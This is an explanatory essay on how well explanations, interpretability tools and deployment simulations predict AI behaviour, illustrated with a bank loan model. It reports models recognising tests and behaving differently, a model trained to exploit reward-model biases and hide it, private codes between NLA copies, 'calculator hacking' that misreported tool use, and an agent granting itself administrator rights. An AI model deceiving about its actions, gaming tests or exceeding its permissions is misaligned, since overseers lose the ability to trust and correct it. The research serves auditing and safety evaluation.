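Language models are convenient observers because they can make thousands of predictions cheaply, but they can also score well without using the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers people's occupations from their biographies. The explanations took three forms: themes that the classifier had learned, important words, and written reasons.

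Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so an observer who always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. Yet a simulator that saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories scored above 70% on several datasets, which means it must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably some of the texts are confusing enough that both systems make the same error. Adding explanations usually changed few of the simulator's predictions.

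Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solved the task themselves. One comparison supports this. When the classifier had to tell dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "Ph.D.", "professor" and "faculty". The simulators' average score was 71.2% with either method, although only the first method's words have much to do with dentists.

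Subtracting a baseline removes from the score what the simulator could predict without the explanation, but a gain close to zero can still mean either that the explanation is worthless or that the simulator didn't use it. A bank that tested explanation software this way could reject a good product because its simulator could already predict credit decisions well without the explanations.

Poché and colleagues also found a flaw in an obvious remedy, which is to hide the names of the categories so that the simulator has to predict "Class 1" or "Class 2" and learn from the explanations how the classifier uses them. They wrote a deliberately empty explanation that only named the category the classifier had chosen. From it, the simulator could learn that Class 1 meant "surgeon", but not how the classifier recognises one. This empty explanation got the highest score of all the methods based on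 themes.

They recommend including an empty explanation of this kind in every such test, so that a method gets credit only for what it adds. They also advise using more cases where the classifier errs, choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve, and reporting results for several simulators separately. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations. Mayne and colleagues found larger gains, which suggests that some stronger simulators do, at least when the explanation concerns a closely related case.

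### Training models to be easier to predict

Once developers can measure an explanation's predictive value, they can train for it. Mayne and colleagues suggest using the NSG as a reward during training, and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies the idea to written reasoning.

A model could earn this kind of reward by describing its decisions more accurately, or by switching to simpler rules that are easier to describe. The bank's supervisor might welcome simpler rules if they were no less accurate. But the model could instead learn phrases that signal its output to one particular simulator, much as the empty explanation did in Poché and colleagues' test. Developers would need to test the trained model's explanations on people, or at least on simulators not used in training, before claiming that anyone understood the model better.

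### Helping on average, in one case, and for the right reason

The claim that explanations help people predict a model's output can mean at least three things: that the explanations help on average, that they are reliable enough to act on in a particular case, or that they help because they identify what determined the output.

There is good evidence that explanations help on average when the observer is a language model and the new case is close to the old one. Mayne and colleagues found this benefit for every model they tested, with each of several sets of predictors. The evidence for human observers is thin. Hase and Bansal found a benefit for only a few methods, and Hong and Roth's volunteers improved by two points.

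An average benefit is not enough for someone predicting a single decision. Suppose a loan officer reads the applicant's refusal letter and predicts that the bank will approve the man with ten years in his job. If the officer did as well as Mayne and colleagues' predictors, about one such prediction in five would be wrong, and the officer couldn't tell which. The tested model's stated confidence may help somewhat, since explanations tended to be more helpful when it was higher. But Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. If the bank already has the man's file, it should run the model on it. Explanations are more valuable to people who can't do that, such as the applicant.

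The claim about causes needs another kind of evidence. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its *plausibility* (whether people find it coherent) and its *utility* (whether it helps them do something). Simulation tests measure utility, but Mayne and colleagues also treat the result as a measure of faithfulness, because they hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's outputs on related inputs.

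That principle is reasonable, but the reverse doesn't hold, because an explanation can help for other reasons. In their own experiment, explanations from other models provided most of the benefit, and those models couldn't have been reporting what happened inside the one under test. Hong and Roth are more cautious and say that an explanation can improve predictions without being a true account of the model's decision process.

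A failed prediction can reveal more about causes than a successful one. GPT-5.2's explanation for staying on course was that it wouldn't take active measures, but in the second case it took one. Unless the second answer was a random deviation, which the researchers could check by asking again, the stated principle can't have decided the first case. Correct predictions, however many there are, can't show as conclusively that a principle did decide a case, because a false explanation may happen to fit every case in the test.

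In the earlier case, the bank tells applicants they were refused because of their debts, but its model based the refusals on postcodes. If people in those postcodes also tend to have heavy debts, an officer who believes the bank's letters will correctly predict the model's decisions on most real applications. Test cases from the bank's own records might therefore never expose the error. Changing only the postcode on a few files would expose it, even if the changed files described applicants unlike any the bank has seen.

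## How technical interpretability research differs, and whether its tools improve prediction

Changing the postcode on a few files would show that the bank's letters are false, but only if someone thought to test postcodes. Technical interpretability researchers hope to avoid that guess by looking inside the model. They mostly study language models, so suppose the bank now uses one to read and decide on written applications. The model refuses the applicant, and the bank's letter gives her debts as the reason.

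### Five differences from the requirement texts

| | Requirement texts | Technical interpretability research |
|---|---|---|
| What they explain | A decision, or a system's overall performance | The representations and computations behind a model's behaviour |
| For whom | Applicants, loan officers, buyers, supervisors | Mainly researchers and people who audit models |
| In what vocabulary | Income, debts, error rates | Activations, features and circuits, and lately plain English |
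| Test of success | The person can contest the decision, or performance meets expectations | The account reconstructs the model's internal state, predicts the effect of an intervention, or exposes a planted secret |
| When the work is finished | The bank has sent its letter or completed its validation, and goes on monitoring | No agreed end point |

A lawyer would check whether the letter gives the applicant the real reasons in words she can use, while a researcher would look for where the model represents her neighbourhood and test whether that representation affects the decision. The researcher's findings could prove the letter false, but someone would still have to rewrite them as a letter the applicant could use.

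The difference in the last row arises partly because technical interpretability research has a more ambitious goal. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional approach as finding interpretable parts that researchers can combine into a cumulative understanding of how a model processes information. A bank can finish a validation report by a deadline, but nobody has defined when such an understanding of a large language model would be complete.

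### Three tools for reading activations

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an *activation*. The later layers use these numbers, but a person can't tell what they mean by looking at them.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) breaks an activation into parts taken from a learned dictionary:

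$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry called a *feature*, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training brings the sum as close as possible to the activation while keeping nearly all the $a_i$ at zero, so each activation needs only a few features. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "poor neighbourhoods". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well may fail when the data change.

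An *activation oracle* answers questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues made theirs by retraining a copy of the model under study on about a million examples. Some examples asked about instructions the model had received, others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the activations. The researchers insert an activation at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt:

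$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here, $v_i$ is the activation from the model under study, $h_i$ is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and the double bars mean length. Rescaling gives the two vectors equal length before they are added, so activations from different sources have a consistent strength.

A supervisor could give an oracle the activations from the refused application and ask, "Does this person live in a poor area?" A correct answer might reveal little, because the oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this problem makes oracles hard to evaluate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present in an activation,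 so a "no" is weak evidence that the model ignored the neighbourhood. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies such blind spots.

A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, train two copies of the model together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

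$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always gives the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't reward true descriptions. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. The descriptions still contained false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular historical source. Claims about general themes were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true.

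A description can also identify an activation without describing it, as a number plate identifies a car. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev on a similar system, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear classifiers were better than the system at sorting the same activations into categories.

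*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a more worrying version of this problem in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. The two copies consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French, and accuracy fell only slightly. This makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but a false statement keeps its meaning when paraphrased or translated, so it could presumably still work as a code.

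Evidence also conflicts on whether training makes false details more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false details for Claude models was substantial but stayed roughly constant during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), which studied three other model families, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. It proposes a different training method to keep the descriptions useful while limiting the unsupported details.

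### Why intervention is stronger evidence of cause

The bank's model takes the whole application as input, so its activations may encode the applicant's neighbourhood even if the neighbourhood doesn't affect the decision. All three tools could correctly detect it either way. To test whether the model uses this information, a researcher can change the activation and see if the decision changes. *Steering* adds a vector to an activation, and *activation patching* replaces the activation with one from another run.

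Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used edited descriptions to steer Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though steering worked only about half the time and some lines made little sense.

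This is only moderate evidence that the description had captured a plan, because adding "mouse" to the description might have just made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem. The model's instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. Steering with a random vector had less effect. The edit didn't name the number the model should give, so the description had probably captured something the model used to choose its answer.

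The result is limited to one setting, in which the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt. The researchers could not reproduce the preference through Anthropic's public service. Steering can also push a model into a state that ordinary text never produces, as the nonsensical lines of verse suggest.

Editing the prompt, as in the postcode test, is also an intervention, and usually an easier one. It gives researchers a reliable result against which to test tools that only read activations, though it doesn't show which internal representation changed the decision.

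### CHIVE: a test on ordinary behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this idea to test all three tools. Three of the four researchers had helped develop NLAs, and all four had worked on activation oracles. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for surprising behaviour and investigates its causes in four steps:

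1. *Sample*: run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen*: have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour. The screener also writes a yes-or-no question that can identify the behaviour in any response.
3. *Investigate*: have an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
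4. *Verify*: have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. Its randomNum function has two inputs, named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from zero to one less than "max", then adds "min", so inputs of 10 and 2 give numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

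In further experiments, renaming only "max" reduced the error rate from about 87% to 17%, and renaming only "min" reduced it to 7%. The error therefore depended mostly on the two names appearing together, just as the loan model refuses only people with both high debts and a short time in their job. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference. Even with a comment explaining what each input did, the error rate was still 73%.

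Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. They dropped the cases in between to reduce the effect of chance. The false claims came from ideas the investigating agent had considered worth testing, so they were not obviously wrong.

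A predictor then read the *transcript* (the prompt and the model's response) and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In one condition it had only the transcript, and in the others it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The target models were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, and the main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. To check that the result didn't depend on Claude, the researchers repeated the Gemma test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

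The table gives the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
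| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar. The tools still didn't help when the researchers varied the number of tool calls, had another Claude model try to improve the prompts overnight, or repeated the test on all 4,433 claims they had before filtering out unclear cases.

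### Why the tools didn't help

Access to a tool did change the predictor's answer on 8% to 16% of claims, usually towards saying that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The NLA descriptions rarely stated what caused a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues examined the descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit link between the edited feature and the behaviour for only three (0.6%). This figure doesn't cover the other two tools. Looser clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictions made from the transcript raised the score by only 0.001.

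In one case, the NLA's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video service Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The descriptions were about examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen him for his fame. Its estimated probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour fell from 0.56 to 0.32, but the behaviour disappeared when the agent changed the default.

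At the bank, a tool might similarly report "poor neighbourhood" at the word where the model states its refusal. The report could be just as accurate if the model had refused the applicant because of her debts, so a supervisor could be wrong to conclude that the neighbourhood caused the refusal.

The NLA sometimes improved predictions. When asked for a small model to run a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. One proposed edit was a reminder that a chatbot has to answer in natural language. The NLA's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from models that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of how likely the reminder was to help.

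This result can be reconciled with the favourable NLA findings because the two came from different tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions recovered known information, such as a user's occupation, and found that the descriptions improved with training. They noted that a language model with the full text would probably do well on the same tests. CHIVE measured what the descriptions added for a predictor that already had the text.

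### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used data from CHIVE to train models to read their own transcripts and predict whether a proposed edit would change their behaviour. Claude Opus ran the investigations for Qwen3-8B. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so it wasn't learning from a stronger model.

Both models became much better at predicting the results of new experiments, including ones on a different type of conversation. Their scores came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's. They also got better at predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer, a task they weren't trained on.

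In one version of the hint test, a user described a dispute and added an opinion about who was at fault. After training, Qwen3-8B recognised 82% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its answer and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. The larger model had no false alarms but recognised only 11%. Someone relying on its yes-or-no answers would have missed 89% of the cases in which the opinion had an effect, a practical weakness that the scores do not show.

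To test whether the models used inside knowledge, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. However, Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, and another study cited by Karvonen and colleagues found an advantage in the hint setting with the same two models. The difference between these results remains unexplained.

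Training models to write explanations had mixed results. On the hint test, the larger model's accuracy at stating whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model's didn't improve. On new CHIVE cases, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The untrained models' explanations didn't help any predictor.

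This contrasts with the gains Mayne and colleagues found for all 18 models they tested. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, since Mayne and colleagues used short records with two possible answers, while the other study used odd behaviour in long, untidy conversations. If so, the gains are more relevant to a bank's application forms than to its customer-service chatbot.

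### What the negative result covers

Predictors in CHIVE could read the model's activations but couldn't steer the model or patch its activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded these methods because they come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast. The study therefore didn't test the methods that give the best evidence from inside the model of what causes its behaviour. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

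The task is also a proxy. Forecasting the result of an edit has no practical use, because anyone with access to the model could run the edit. People need interpretability tools most when no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues reasonably argue that a tool's failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for harder ones. But the known answers here concern causes visible in the transcript, where a careful reader already does well. A tool could add more when the transcript contains no trace of the cause.

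They leave open why the tools failed. Activations may not contain the causal relationship, in which case researchers would need to study the model's weights or circuits (the connected parts that carry out a computation). The relationship may also be in the activations but missing from the tools' output, or the predictors may need a better way of using the tools.

### Audits of deliberately altered models

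The tools have done better in *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to have a secret and test whether an auditor can discover it. Because the researchers know the secret, they can check the auditor's answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* evaluates automated auditors the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier game. Its training included invented documents about 52 supposed biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it did so. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

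According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a company summary of the research, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA didn't help auditors find significantly more of the individual habits. Anthropic calls the auditing game a "toy model of misalignment" and treats the results cautiously.

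Activation oracles had similar success with smaller secrets. In the 2025 study, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of the model Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best method that didn't look inside the model on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. On the third, it did worse than getting the model to finish a sentence such as "The secret is...".

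*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead used an NLA to describe how an altered model's activations differed from the original model's. This recovered the secret word for most of the altered models tested.

The CHIVE researchers have a plausible explanation for the contrast. A secret word such as "moon" stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. In the randomNum case, the cause was already visible, so finding "max" and "min" in the activations added no new information. The researchers also say that results in auditing games can depend heavily on how the altered model was trained.

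The bank's supervisor might therefore find these tools more useful for checking whether a supplier's model has a hidden aim than for predicting which applicant the model will reject next. Even for hidden aims, most of the evidence comes from secrets that researchers deliberately planted in models.

### What researchers want from interpretability

Some researchers want to know a model's reasons because good behaviour in tests can have more than one explanation. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which introduced the chocolate-loving model, warns of AI systems that are "right for the wrong reasons" and show people what they want to see. Two models might pass every test, one because it follows its instructions and the other because it recognises the tests. Knowing the mechanism behind each model's behaviour should help researchers predict how the two would differ in situations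 nobody has tested.

Anthropic's results give this concern some support. NLA descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16% of cases during a destructive coding exercise, although it never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% on a standard programming benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe what the model believed, but the measure rose and fell as expected when they steered the model or made the tests more realistic. They recommend using it only to compare situations, because a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

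Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE paper applies the more practical standard that a tool should help someone do a task better than they could without it. It applies this standard even to *hypothesis generation*, for which researchers often recommend unreliable tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs to investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLAs' descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

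Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models descriptions of this behaviour and three others from the NLA paper, without the causes. For every behaviour, the cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. They expect that a leading model can usually come up with a roughly correct cause within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, they argue, it is important to get better at telling which hypothesis is right. The test covers only four behaviours, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so it may exaggerate how easy the causes are to guess.

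Other researchers settle for understanding less about mechanisms. In their 2025 paper, Karvonen and colleagues accept that activation oracles offer a simple way to ask questions instead of mechanistic understanding, and that users can't see how an oracle reached its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't currently reveal the algorithms a model uses, and that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words. These limits apply to particular tools and don't prove that a full account of a large model is impossible. Both papers use their tools in audits without such an account.

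The bank's supervisor could take the same approach. If an NLA's output repeatedly mentioned poor neighbourhoods while the model processed applications, the supervisor could treat this as a lead, have the bank change the postcodes on a few hundred files, and count how many decisions changed.

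## Whether predictions hold when conditions change

The supervisor's postcode test shows what the same model would decide about the same file with one detail changed. The bank can run the test in minutes and knows every difference between the two files. Predicting how the model will behave in use is harder, because applicants write what they like, the bank updates the model and its instructions, and the model makes far more decisions than anyone has tested. An observer who can predict the model's output on a slightly altered input may still be unable to predict its behaviour in use.

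### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose staff check 3,000 refusal letters drafted by the bank's language model and find no invented interest rates. If each letter has the same probability $p$ of containing one, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean letters is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

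If a bank has a clean record over 3,000 letters, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%, so the record is compatible with about 1,000 bad letters in a million. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the bank would need 3 million clean letters to lower the bound to one in a million.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The test cases are independent, random draws from the cases the model will meet in use.
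- The model, its instructions and its tools stay the same.
- One test covers as much activity as one use.
- The model behaves in tests as it does in use.
- The checkers notice every failure.

If the checkers catch only half of the bad letters, for example, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

### How the assumptions fail

Distribution shift breaks the first assumption. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) forecast how often several GPT-5 models would misbehave in ChatGPT. Forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations differed from the real rates by an average factor of 1.75. The factor rose to 2.44 for forecasts based on a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. A bank that tested its model on applications from a good year could similarly mispredict how the model would behave in a recession, and a larger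 sample from the good year wouldn't help.

A language model's answers also vary randomly, so a question that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one later. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that models sometimes gave useful instructions in reply to dangerous questions they usually refused. One safe answer to a question rules out only failure rates above 95% for that question. The 3/n bound allows for this randomness as long as every test uses a fresh question. If the bank asks 100 questions 30 times each, it can't count the answers as 3,000 independent tests, because it has still tried only 100 questions.

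A new model version breaks the second assumption. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". Tests that found no problem in the previous version could not have ruled this out. A model can also change without a new name, for instance when its developer edits the *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour they tracked varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

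One use of an AI agent can involve hundreds of actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a run of 300 actions has about a 26% chance of at least one failure. The actions aren't independent, though, because an obstacle at one step affects what the agent tries next. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI described an agent in training that had to publish a post showing a specified time on a mock social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself administrator rights and used them to change the time, although a test of its first few actions would have shown nothing unusual.

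The fourth assumption fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

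A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test could pass 3,000 tests and still fail regularly with customers. In one set of tests for deceptive behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. A model may recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, but Williams and colleagues also judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in tests of this kind than in realistic conversations.

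### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, sought to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. They start from a question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Two questions may both get safe answers in a test even though one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure and the other 1 in a billion. Measuring these probabilities shows which questions are more likely to produce a failure.

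They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of questions increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants, estimated from the ten riskiest questions in the test.

In the bank's case, suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a bad letter once in $10^5$ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 produces one once in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen by a fifth, from 5 to 4. Under the formula, it falls by another fifth with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 3.2 and then 2.56. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce a bad letter about once in 360 attempts, although the bank may never have seen one in its tests.

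In the main experiments, language models wrote questions seeking instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they can make an unsafe model look ready for release.

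Jones and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions about whether an AI would seek power or resist a shutdown, while varying the system prompt. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one. They acknowledge that the answers might not match behaviour in more open-ended settings.

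The method requires later questions to come from the same source as the test questions, though nobody needs to know why a question is risky. Jones and colleagues didn't study distribution shift, and their largest forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test. People trying to misuse a model also change their questions when one fails, so the real risk could be higher than the forecast.

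### Matching a task's demands to a system's abilities

A language model's average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, doesn't show which problems the model would get wrong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict success on each problem.

The researchers wrote 18 scales for rating a task's demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a subject or understanding what other people believe. Level 0 means the task makes no demand of that kind, and the top category is 5 or above. A language model rates each task on every scale. To assess a system, the researchers run it on 16,108 rated questions and estimate its ability on each scale from its results.

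In a simplified example from Zhou and colleagues with four scales, a system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system will probably fail, because the task requires level 4 on the second scale and the system is only at level 2. To make better predictions, they train a separate program, called an *assessor*, on the demand ratings and the system's past successes and failures.

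The tests of the approach covered 15 language models and 63 tasks. The assessors predicted success better than programs that worked directly from the question text, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from the assessors' training data. This gives the method some protection against distribution shift, because a new task may place demands on a model similar to those of tasks the assessors were trained on. The bank could use the method to decide which documents to give its language model and which to give a loan officer.

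Zhou and colleagues say this method explains failures as well as predicting them. "The task needed more reasoning than the system can do" is a useful explanation, but it summarises the system's record without identifying what happened inside the system. The method also predicts only whether a system can do a task, not whether it will do something else along the way, as the agent did when it changed the time on the social media post while succeeding at its task.

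### Replaying real conversations before release

Williams and colleagues' own method, *deployment simulation*, is the closest of the three to forecasting conduct. It works like this:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and delete the model's last reply.
2. Have the new model write a reply instead.
3. Use another language model to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
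4. Treat those rates as a forecast, and repeat the count on real conversations after release.

OpenAI researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but incorporated a software change made after the model's release. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier GPT-5 models. According to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, the median error across all these forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

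The main alternative was a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used to assess new models. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). This is strong evidence against using difficult prompts to forecast ordinary behaviour, though that wasn't their main purpose.

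On average, replaying conversations predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well as simply assuming that it would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. Replaying was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its advantage was clearer for the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning. It was more accurate for eight of those 11.

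The worst error was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the software behind ChatGPT. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the replay had matched ChatGPT perfectly. The conversations had changed less than the researchers had feared.

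Replaying conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. The method is much less useful for rare failures, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate that high would take 600,000 messages with no failures. The main study also regenerated only one reply per conversation, so it couldn't show what a model might do over hundreds of actions.

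### How far explanations reach by comparison

| Basis of the forecast | What it can predict | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues' extrapolation | How risky the worst question in a larger set will be | Questions of a different kind |
| Zhou and colleagues' profiles | Whether a system will succeed at a particular task | Unwanted actions on the way to success |
| Williams and colleagues' replay | How common each kind of misbehaviour will be after release | Very rare failures and new kinds of use |
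| An explanation of one past output | The output on a similar case | Distant cases and changed models |

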